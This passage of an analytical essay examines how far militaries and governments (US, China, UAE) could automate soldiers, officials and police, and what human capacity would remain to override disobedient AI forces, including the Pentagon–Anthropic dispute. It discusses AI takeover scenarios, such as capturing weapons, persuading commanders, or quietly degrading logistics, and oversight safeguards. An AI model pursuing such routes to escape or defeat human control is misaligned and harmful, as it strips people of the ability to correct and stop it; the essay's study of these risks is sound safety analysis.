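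So the faction would also need protection that the corps could not switch off, most obviously a human bodyguard. Some evidence suggests that bodyguards work. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025) found that coups between 1950 and 2017 succeeded more often when the plotters captured the leader, and that capture appeared less likely where the regime had already created a presidential guard. A bodyguard of a few hundred could not defeat a robot army, and a corps of engineers without heavy weapons would find it hard to storm a defended palace. But the two groups could still remove the faction if their commanders agreed to, so the faction would have to keep both content for as long as it relied on the machines.

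As with any human reserve, the faction would do better to have both groups in place before the machines entered service. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the finding that timing is essential when a dictator divides his forces, because the army may retaliate. Adding a human corps later would resemble the order of 10 June 2023, which gave an armed force three weeks' notice that it would lose its independence.

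## The Chinese and American militaries in 2026: from partial to total automation

By 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese military had handed its fighting over to machines. In the United States, AI systems helped officers find and rank targets, but people still flew the drones, maintained the aircraft and approved the strikes. China's military newspaper was printing far more about AI than it had in 2018, and the country's top command was almost empty. Both governments wanted more automation. How much they come to rely on it will depend on whether automation is a ratchet, a process in which each step makes the next easier and reversal harder.

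### What machines do in the American military

Steckler, a former army aviation officer, surveyed American military AI for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research centre. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that the military's AI consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

The best known of these tools is Palantir's Maven Smart System. For years it relied mainly on computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, and it recently added Anthropic's language model, Claude. According to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, the military once processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised the figure to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000. In the 2026 war on Iran, American forces struck more than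 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, far fewer than the software could process. Steckler judges that the extra speed neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights.

Military drones still depend heavily on people. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of uncrewed machines a year, most of them small drones that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Some can keep heading for a chosen target after they lose contact with the pilot, but every system still needs at least one pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. A small drone cannot carry the batteries and computers that full autonomy would require, and the best object-recognition models perform about 30 per cent worse on portable hardware than in the laboratory.

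Larger aircraft have more room, and Steckler thinks capable autonomy is within reach for the YFQ-44A, a pilotless jet that the American company Anduril designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. The United States may therefore end up with a few large machines that fly themselves and many cheap ones with human pilots.

People also decide when to use force. A Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but leaves much room to argue about what is appropriate. Officers' doubts also slow automation. In 2024 the captain of an American warship facing attacks by Yemen's Houthi forces postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. War on the Rocks warned in August 2026 that AI would stay confined to a few Pentagon offices unless the department built up the staff and infrastructure to spread it.

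### China's missing commanders

There is more public evidence about China's military doctrine than about the machines it uses. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the country's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* reports that only one general then remained beside Xi Jinping on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. That general, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field, according to Lim's *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). Lim attributes the purges to Xi's distrust of his commanders, while China Leadership Monitor finds that most were meant to clean up corrupt parts of the army before its centenary in 2027.

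The commission's official newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, meanwhile kept assuring readers that AI could not replace experienced commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles it published between January 2018 and June 2026 and picked out about 57,000 on AI, command or party control. The number of articles stating that a human commander keeps final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The usual reason given was that only a person can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Software may sort sensor data and draft options, but a commander must choose among them.

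Much of this increase came from the growth in the newspaper's AI coverage, which rose from 967 articles to 2,513 over the same years. The share of those articles affirming human command rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. The number linking AI to command roughly tripled, growing nearly as fast as the number affirming human command. The figures therefore show that the position on human command held steady as interest in AI grew, and perhaps hardened slightly.

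Lim identified themes by combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, without classifying the articles by hand, so the counts measure how often certain wording appears. Everything in the newspaper has official approval, so it is good evidence of the institution's commitments but poor evidence of what officers privately think. It also cannot show whether a commander in a real operation would examine the machine's options or just accept the top one.

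Lim argues that Xi hopes AI will make up for commanders he does not trust. According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary, Lim also argues that political pressure distorts the data on which the AI systems depend. If an officer tries to please his superiors by exaggerating his unit's readiness, any planning software that uses his report will rely on the same false figure. A ruler who turned to AI because he distrusted his officers' reports might therefore get plans based on those reports.

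Xi still has a very large human army, but he has removed senior commanders faster than anyone could replace them, whether by promoting other officers or by using software. Officers need decades of service to become generals, as the Iraqi government discovered after 2003.

### A false report and a missed warning

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to examine the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo, according to *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (Raw Story, 2026).

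The military planned to intercept the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* relays CNN's account that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air. Before the operation began, a special operations analyst discovered that the report came from AI. It is unclear whether this analyst or a colleague had used the chatbot. One of CNN's sources, all anonymous, called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

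The error arose because someone trusted the chatbot. A person caught it in time because the chatbot's answer had to pass through several stages of human work before anyone could board the ship. If one AI system had written the report, a second had planned the interception and a third had sent an uncrewed boat, people would have had fewer chances to ask where the claim came from.

Human checking also fails. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school in February. An intelligence analyst had left a note that the building was a school, but the people planning the strike missed it, and the computer systems involved did not share information. The person who notices a mistake needs a way to reach someone who can stop the attack.

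Humans can still review the targets a faster system produces, but more reviewers are needed. If each target takes one person ten minutes, two or three people working eight-hour shifts could review 100 targets a day, and just over 100 people could review 5,000. That is a tiny number for the American armed forces, but a faction that had dismissed most of its staff might struggle to find even 100 qualified people it trusted.

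### Five links in the ratchet

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how people could lose control of AI without the AI rebelling. An organisation first uses AI for emails and administrative tasks, then for managing whole departments and supply chains. The work becomes too fast and complicated for people to follow, so the organisation needs more AI to keep up. Eventually it cannot switch the systems off without enormous disruption, and its people no longer have the skills to take over. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect armed forces to follow the same course, because a military that gave up AI would be outmatched.

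This is an argument about incentives, developed mainly for the economy and applied to armies in a single paragraph. It is easier to test when applied to five separate pressures: savings, the speed of combat, adoption by rivals, falling recruitment, and equipment with no place for a crew.

AI-assisted navigation saves drones and pilots' time, but so far it has not reduced the number of people an army needs. A 2025 estimate that Steckler cites put the share of drones reaching their targets at 10 to 20 per cent without it and 70 to 80 per cent with it. An army would therefore need fewer than two drones for each one that arrived, instead of five to ten, although the strikes remain imprecise. Steckler expects that a much larger fleet would increase the demand for engineers, maintainers and planners even if each pilot could control several drones. An army can easily reverse this step while it still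 has pilots, because they can fly the drones without the software.

The speed of combat could do more to push people out of military decisions. If two automated forces fight each other, the side that waits for human approval may lose before the approval arrives. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, uses the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which combat outpaces human thought. But in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said the shift would take decades. Present delays often come from rules that commanders could change. American pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

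Radio jamming creates a more immediate pressure for autonomy, because a drone that loses its signal must either operate on its own or fail. Yet many units in Ukraine kept the pilot by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. An army can also require human approval when there is time for a decision. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose compulsory approval whenever a situation crosses a set threshold of escalation, along with records that inspectors can audit. They warn that people who merely supervise a system tend to become passive and defer to it. Compulsory approval would suit a decision to board a foreign ship much better than a decision to intercept an incoming missile.

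Fear of rivals is already shaping policy. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models, and officials told CNN that the United States could not afford to fall behind China. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a voluntary pause would hold, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and neither side could check that the other had stopped. An agreement with reliable inspections, or a conspicuous failure by a rival's automated force, might slow the race.

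Ukraine is the clearest example of a rival forcing an army to change. Its senior leaders resisted small piloted drones until Russia gained an early advantage and front-line units demanded them. But those drones required tens of thousands of new pilots. Competition pushes an army towards whatever wins battles, which in Ukraine has so far meant more trained people.

AI shows little sign yet of shrinking military recruitment or training. The United States has opened new drone courses, including a three-week army course that runs six times a year. But in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its weapons-testing office, which checks such machines, to cut its staff by nearly 74 per cent, though nobody has shown that AI was the reason. If an army did stop training people, the time it needed to recover would vary greatly by role. A Ukrainian drone pilot takes about three months to become minimally effective,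 while an American operator of a larger drone needs at least a year of schooling. The remaining staff might also lose skills they no longer practised.

Switching to equipment with no place for a human crew would be the hardest step to undo. A retrained pilot cannot fly a jet that has no cockpit, unless its designers included remote controls. Such designs are spreading, but leaving out the crew is harder than it looks. Austin Gray, an executive at the uncrewed-ship company Blue Water Autonomy, asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into a ship's air intake. Sailors would clean it out, but there is no obvious way to do that without them. A military could protect itself by keeping older crewed equipment, along with the mechanics and spare parts to run it. Buying crewed equipment again after scrapping it would be slow. The programme for the F-35, a crewed fighter, has had more than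 a decade of delays.

In 2026, then, savings and rivalry were pushing both countries towards automation, and the need for speed might do so later. Either government could have switched off its military AI and still had an army to command, though a slower one, so the AI systems could not have bargained for better terms. Hendrycks et al. describe a plausible future, but the changes that would make automation hard to reverse had barely begun.

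### Steckler's objection

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) thinks that people who worry about AI seizing military power underestimate the obstacles it would face. Steckler responds to researchers such as Ajeya Cotra, who has suggested that AI agents might gain control of an AI company while governments and armed forces came to depend on the company's systems. Steckler cites *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, as a summary of such scenarios.

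Steckler argues that an AI would need a motive to take over, the physical means to defeat or deter armed forces, and humans careless enough to let it. It could try to capture existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or frighten commanders into standing down. Takeover scenarios most often involve capturing existing weapons, but he thinks the size and physical nature of the American military would make this difficult.

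The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Its equipment includes thousands of combat aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces, and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is physically guarded, operated by hand and disconnected from the internet. Steckler, one of hundreds of company commanders, was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid. Even today's "AI-enabled" drones need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

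Replacing all this would take a long time. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. In 2023 it launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Steckler concedes that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but a takeover would require overcoming all of them, and each one makes success less likely. Meanwhile, the world would grow more alert to the danger.

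The point about equipment is very persuasive for now. Steckler's helicopters would still need fuel, spare parts and orders, and officials want AI to help manage logistics and supply chains. A hostile system might therefore weaken a human force gradually without disabling any aircraft. But soldiers with full fuel tanks and their own ammunition could do a lot before supplies ran out.

His argument from multiplying improbabilities is weaker, because it works only if the obstacles are fairly independent. Suppose there were five, each with a 50 per cent chance of giving way. If they were independent, all five would give way about 3 per cent of the time. If one crisis could remove them all, the probability would be close to that of the crisis itself. Steckler's own Carnegie study predicts that a total war with an equal opponent would quickly remove most political and bureaucratic obstacles, and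 somewhat later resistance within the military. It also predicts that technical limits, missing components and the difficulty of reorganising units would persist, so the true probability is probably between these two estimates.

Militaries can also procure cheap machines much faster than Replicator did. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. Ukraine has cut the time for testing and approving some uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes a lag in the Cold War, when laser-guided bombs worked long before they were widely used, but treats AI as different from technologies that stalled in this way. LUCAS and most of the Ukrainian systems still need human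 crews, however.

The most important assumption in Steckler's objection is that the faction would keep its human troops. Two million troops who can operate their equipment by hand are an excellent fallback force, and a misaligned AI would have great difficulty defeating them. But a faction that saw those troops as rivals might remove them itself.

### Would a faction face the same brakes?

Steckler's Carnegie study sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds. He does not consider a faction that is dismissing its rivals, so the last column shows how his list applies to that case.

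| Obstacle | How it slows the American military | Would it slow a faction? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limits | Small drones cannot work reliably without pilots | Yes, though controlling a familiar city may be easier than fighting an army |
| Military culture | Officers fit new systems into old ways of fighting | Less, if it dismisses those officers |
| Bureaucracy | Purchases pass through many offices | Much less |
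| Politics | Congress protects old equipment and the jobs that go with it | Very little, once it controls the budget |
| Industry | Parts from outside China are scarce and expensive | Yes, though it might need fewer machines |
| Testing | Evaluators may spend years checking a complex system | Only if it chooses to test |
| Integration | Units must learn to use, repair and supply the machines | Yes, with fewer experienced people to help |
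| Human oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force | Only as much as its leaders wish |

Legal and political obstacles would largely disappear for a faction that had taken over the state. The US Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it. The faction could just order it. It would also have an unusually strong motive to change the military quickly. Steckler thinks the American military will struggle to do so without a threat to its existence, and a faction that expects its own soldiers to overthrow it faces such a threat even in peacetime.

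A faction might also need far fewer machines. The American military prepares to fight China across an ocean, while a faction could begin with the capital, the main roads and the broadcasting stations. Its robots would have good maps and probably no enemy jamming their signals. Even so, it would be hard to run them without any human operators. Waymo's driverless taxis keep to roads the company has already checked, and they still need help from remote human operators when they get into difficulty. An armed robot patrol would also have to deal with crowds, barricades and people trying to deceive it.

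Manufacturing and repair would slow a faction about as much as they would slow anyone else. It can dismiss a regiment much faster than it can produce thousands of working robots. Mahmud II faced a similar delay after he destroyed the Janissaries, and Russia invaded before he had replaced them. A cautious faction would keep its soldiers until the machines were ready, and so have a fallback force for some years. A frightened one might dismiss them early and then have to give each new machine more authority than it had planned, because there was nobody else to do the work.

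A faction could save the most time by cutting testing and oversight, since it could abolish both by decree. A single memorandum eliminated most of the American testing office's staff. But evaluators are the most likely to discover that a machine ignores certain orders, and human commanders are the most likely to notice when it does so in the field. Without them, the faction would get its new enforcers sooner but know much less about whether they would obey.

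## Replacing officials and police: the Emirates and the United States, 2025–2026

Civilian offices are easier to automate than armies because much of their work is already reading and filling in forms on a screen. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI would take over half of its federal government's operations within two years, and promised to retrain its staff. The United States shed about a tenth of its federal civilian workforce in 2025, mostly before AI could do their work. Few of these officials carried weapons, but soldiers sent to stop a machine army would need officials to pay them, supply them and tell them which substation feeds the charging depots.

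### What the Emirates promised and what they have deployed

At a cabinet meeting on 23 April, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Emirates' prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the plan to adopt agentic AI, which is software that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he said the government would use it "for autonomous execution and decision-making", and that AI models could already run a series of actions "without human intervention". He also said the government would assess ministers and directors general on how fast they made the change. This gives them a reason to report progress and to keep quiet about an agent that works badly.

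In May the cabinet made ministers and agency heads responsible for the change in their own organisations. It also approved a first list of services to convert and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Two days later the government launched its first four agents. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them mostly as assistants, which is much less than the April announcement promised. One supports purchasing teams, another checks data for tax audits, a third looks up information for staff who answer the public, and the fourth manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults.

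In June the government gave each federal body 90 days to launch an agentic service. But according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities*, the last phase consists of defining requirements and drawing up initial plans, so a ministry could apparently meet the deadline without any working software. The priority areas include procurement, finance and internal audit, which would normally check the other two. In September the prime minister unveiled an AI adviser for the cabinet, as Al Amir (2026) reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*.

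The cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November. The target was now to have models "supported by Agentic AI" across half of government operations, which sounds more modest than autonomous decision-making. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists other targets, such as halving the time government operations take, but gives no count of the services already converted. Mira, an assistant that will let people request federal services in their own words, is due in March 2027.

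Some automation predated the plan. Presight, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, told The National (2026) that it processes two million decisions a day within the Emirati government. The figure is the company's own, and a "decision" might be anything from sorting a document to routing an ambulance. Spending one minute checking each decision would take about 4,200 people working eight-hour shifts, so officials probably do not review most of them individually.

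### Who can reverse a decision

Emirati officials say that people will stay in charge. In January 2026, three months before the larger plan, the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said that when AI is used in making laws and regulations, responsibility and authority "must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) reports that officials will keep judgement over consequential matters. The government's public guide, UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), promises human support "when needed" but also describes systems that analyse information and make decisions themselves.

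No official said in these statements what counts as a consequential matter or which office could overturn an agent's decision. Participants at an ORF Middle East roundtable wanted appeals, access to a human decision-maker and a way to reverse decisions built in from the start. They had not settled who should answer for an agent's actions, with candidates ranging from the software developer to the individual official. Experts interviewed for Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* wanted the government to turn its policy documents into working controls.

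Reversing one decision is much easier than returning a whole service to human staff. An official who has the file and the authority can cancel a mistaken tax bill in minutes. But if the government lost confidence in the tax agent, it would need enough people who could audit returns without it.

For now the Emirates still have their whole civil service to fall back on. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's taskforce, said that AI was meant to enhance people, not replace them, according to Dubai Eye's *UAE steps up Agentic AI drive for next phase of government transformation*. The government has announced training for its employees, with help from nine technology companies, as Ata (2026) reports in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*. It could return the agents' work to those employees almost immediately, so the agents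 have no leverage.

This could change without mass dismissals. The training teaches employees to use AI tools, and an HR manager quoted by The National expects staff to spend less time on routine work and more on supervising and checking AI systems. A new recruit who has only supervised an AI tax agent may not know how to audit a return. If the government also stopped replacing people who retired, it could keep all its 2026 promises and still lose the ability to do this work without AI over a decade or two.

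As part of the plan, the cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform with a single secure gateway, on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents. A small team in control of that gateway might be able to disconnect many agents at once. But a fault or a disobedient system at the gateway could also stop many ministries together, which would have been less likely with separate systems.

### The American cuts

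The American government made its cuts in the opposite order. In January 2025 President Donald Trump's administration offered most federal civilian employees pay through the end of September if they agreed to resign, and about 154,000 accepted. Others retired or lost their jobs, including thousands of probationary employees, who were mostly new to their posts. In November Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management, put the year's departures at about 317,000 and its new hires at about 68,000. The net loss was roughly 249,000, out of a workforce of about 2.4 million.

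Some agencies discovered that they had dismissed people they needed. In February the Energy Department fired staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. News reports put the number at 300 or more, while the department said it was fewer than 50. Within days the agency withdrew most of the dismissals, but it had trouble reaching some of the staff because they had lost their government email accounts. The Agriculture Department also tried to bring back several employees working on bird flu, saying it had dismissed them by mistake.

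Other gaps took longer to show. In September, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, asked hundreds of former employees to return after about seven months away. The Associated Press reported that 131 leases had expired while the government was still occupying the buildings. Earlier in the year, the agency had given about 1,500 of its staff a chatbot that could draft emails, summarise text and write code, but could not arrange to move an office out before its lease ended.

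The clearest example of an official presenting AI as a substitute for staff concerned tax collection. The Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025. In May, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress he expected better technology and the AI boom to help keep collections strong. But by August, the agency was asking some employees who had accepted the resignation offer to stay.

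The number of people across the government who accepted an invitation to return is much less certain than the number who left. The quick reversals also had unusual advantages, since the people had left only days or months before, many were still drawing pay, and their old offices still existed. By contrast, Iraq took years to bring back Saddam's officers after the American-led occupation authority had dissolved their army. The American state also kept its armed forces and about nine-tenths of its civilian staff, so the president always had people to carry out orders. The cuts do show how easily a government can dismiss people without knowing what they do.

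### What officials provide besides obedience

*Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they do or think, and that AI is closing this gap by combining records once kept in separate systems. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises an article Gunitsky wrote with the security technologist Bruce Schneier, which describes how autocrats could use AI against this resistance, either by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more.

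China's experience with an anti-corruption system called Zero Trust suggests that officials can resist being monitored. According to Gunitsky, the system compared entries in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019, under pressure from the officials it monitored. Gunitsky thinks it "probably worked too well". His account is brief and second-hand, and legal or technical problems may have contributed to the decision. If it is right, the officials succeeded because local governments still needed them, and a faction that had already replaced its officials would not face this resistance.

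But the faction would also lose several things that it could not easily get from machines it no longer trusted, including independent records. Suppose the robot army reports that 2,000 of its 20,000 machines are out of service. A clerk who keeps a separate ledger of spare parts can tell whether the repair shops have been idle, which would suggest the report is false. If the same AI system writes the report and keeps the ledger, comparing them doesn't show whether the report is true.

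The Emirates are moving towards shared records for ordinary administrative reasons. In April the cabinet made digital records the official source of core data for government services and adopted the principle of collecting data once and using it across agencies. This saves people from giving the same information to several offices and removes many discrepancies between files, but it also means that errors can no longer be found by comparing two offices' files. Regularly copying the records to paper, or to a computer without a network connection, would cheaply restore some of this ability to find errors if somebody checked the copy against the shared records.

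Human record-keepers can be unreliable too, as Iraq's 50,000 absent soldiers showed. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that junior officials in a dictatorship may suppress alerts if leaders demand stability, or inflate threats if leaders demand vigilance. A useful independent record must therefore come from someone who gains nothing by falsifying it.

Officials also know things about their districts that nobody has entered in a database. Anastasopoulos and Lian draw here on the political scientist James C. Scott, who warned that states govern by simplified maps of society that eventually conflict with local knowledge. In a crisis, the missing details might be practical, such as which switch still works by hand or which warehouse manager can release fuel without an electronic order.

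Finally, officials can keep the state running if they have to turn the AI systems off. Soldiers need food and fuel within days and pay within weeks, whereas a state with reserves can go for months without collecting much tax. At Samarra, al-Mu'tazz lost his throne because he could not find 50,000 dinars to pay his troops. Even a faction with plenty of money could face the same danger if nobody could pay the soldiers without the payroll system.

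Gunitsky argues that replacing officials would not free a ruler from human subordinates, because a small group of engineers would still have to build, maintain and retrain the systems. These engineers could decide which warnings reached the ruler, or delay an alert while a rival marched on the capital. After many IT specialists left Russia in 2022, the government exempted IT firms from taxes, subsidised IT workers' mortgages and protected them from conscription. It offered these benefits widely because it could not know in advance which engineers it would need.

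These engineers are a threat to a faction but also a safeguard against disobedient machines, since they may be the only people who know how to disconnect the systems. Gunitsky expects rulers to need them for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who believes the systems will soon run themselves. If that researcher is right, the engineers would no longer be a threat to the ruler, but they couldn't help him either.

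### Automated surveillance and human arrests

Software can do the surveillance part of police work fairly well, but it can barely make arrests. In an October 2026 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "last-mile problem" for a regime's continued need for people to make arrests even when it can automate surveillance. The regime therefore still depends on police officers being willing to act at the moment when their refusal would hurt it most.

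Iran is the starkest example in the two scholars' earlier essay. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women without the compulsory head covering, but many women still defied the law. In January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that more than 30,000 people may have died. The government could use cameras to identify protesters, but it relied on armed men to clear the streets.

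Surveillance can also create more work for the police. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is 99 per cent accurate. It would probably catch nearly all of the ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If two officers spent an hour checking each person, one scan would take 2,500 eight-hour shifts, or five days' work for a force of 500. A regime could skip the checks and punish everyone on the list, but that would make it many new enemies.

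The two authors believe that better AI could make this problem much smaller but cannot remove it. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, the same scan would flag about 100 innocent people, and 25 officers could visit them all in a day. There would still be about ten false alarms for each real threat. People also learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, so a government might not sustain such accuracy for long.

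A government that can block people's travel, payments or phone service from an office has less need for police to arrest them one by one. During the Covid-19 pandemic, China's health-code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they could travel or even leave home. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of angry bank customers red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Such restrictions work best against scattered individuals who still want to use trains and banks. The health codes did not prevent the mass protests against Covid controls later that year.

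The last-mile problem protects the public only while arrests still need people, and armed robots would end that need. A faction at that point would have lost its police as well as its soldiers. Police officers with pistols could not defeat a robot army, but a faction that still had them could use them to guard power stations, keep order while the machines were off, and arrest anyone who was helping the machines.

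### Which civilians would matter in a confrontation

The president from the earlier example has 20,000 police robots and one loyal infantry brigade. If the robots disobey, the brigade can surround the charging depots, but it may not know how to cut off their power without also cutting it to its own radios and the city's hospitals. The table separates the civilian work that would help her override the robots from work that mainly keeps the government running.

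| Civilian work | Use against a disobedient machine force | When its absence would be felt |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Operators cut power to the depots by hand and keep it on elsewhere | Within hours |
| Communications | Technicians disconnect the command links and run a separate network for people | Within hours |
| Records | Clerks supply the locations of depots and the addresses of former soldiers | Before the attempt begins |
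| Supply | Storekeepers feed and fuel the human force and withhold spare parts from the machines | Within days |
| Police | Officers guard key sites and keep order | Within days |
| Pay | Clerks pay soldiers in cash from a list kept off the network | Within weeks |
| Tax | Collectors fund a long struggle, though reserves can cover a short one | After months |
| Licences, benefits and enquiries | No direct use, though failures would lose the government public support | After weeks or months |

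By this measure, most of what the Emirates have automated so far has little effect on the government's ability to override its machines. A government could lose its tax-audit and customer-service agents and still confront an armed opponent. The IT services agent matters more, because technicians might need the systems it manages in order to disconnect anything else. Procurement matters to the extent that it covers food, fuel and equipment for a human force.

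The essential civilians could be a small group. If the president's brigade has 4,000 soldiers and a clerk can pay 100 of them a day, eight clerks could pay the whole brigade in a five-day week. They would need cash, an up-to-date list and some practice. Keeping electricity and communications running would take more people with rarer skills, and they would have to be able to reach the equipment and work it by hand.

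None of these people could override an armed machine force alone. Robots could occupy a substation before its operators arrived, or run for a time on generators and stored power. The civilians could help only if soldiers got them to the equipment and protected them there. They might also refuse to help a faction that had just dismissed most of their colleagues.

But a faction has less to fear from electricians and payroll clerks than from generals. Electricians and clerks can strike, leak and demand higher wages, but they cannot seize power by force. The faction could therefore safely keep them even if it disbanded its army. It might still dismiss them to save money without first finding out what they did, much as the Energy Department apparently did with its nuclear staff.

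## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: depending on those who supply the AI

A government could keep all its electricians and payroll clerks and still depend on the company that makes its AI. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, quarrelled with Anthropic over two restrictions on how the military could use its model, Claude. The department gave itself six months to remove Claude from its systems, although it had a full human staff and other suppliers. A government that had already dismissed its staff would probably find it much harder to replace its AI.

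### Two restrictions in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

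In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which concerned autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to the military. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions, which implied that the military could not do without it.

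Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, which would be a kind of hold-up, but the history doesn't fit that description very well. The restrictions had applied from the start, and the department wanted new terms. A company exploiting its customer's dependence would also have made leaving difficult, but Amodei had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

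Still, officials had some grounds for unease. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

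### Conflicting rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review his use of one of them. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the law it was reviewing, partly because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war.

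Officials first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. They stopped defending this claim after Anthropic gave evidence, which they did not dispute, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a copy running on the department's systems. Such a copy does not change, and Anthropic can only offer a new version to replace it, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government then relied on a narrower concern, that Anthropic might secretly train something harmful into the next version.

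Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law concerned sabotage by an adversary, and she found no evidence that Anthropic planned any. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box", a model whose workings nobody can inspect. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public.

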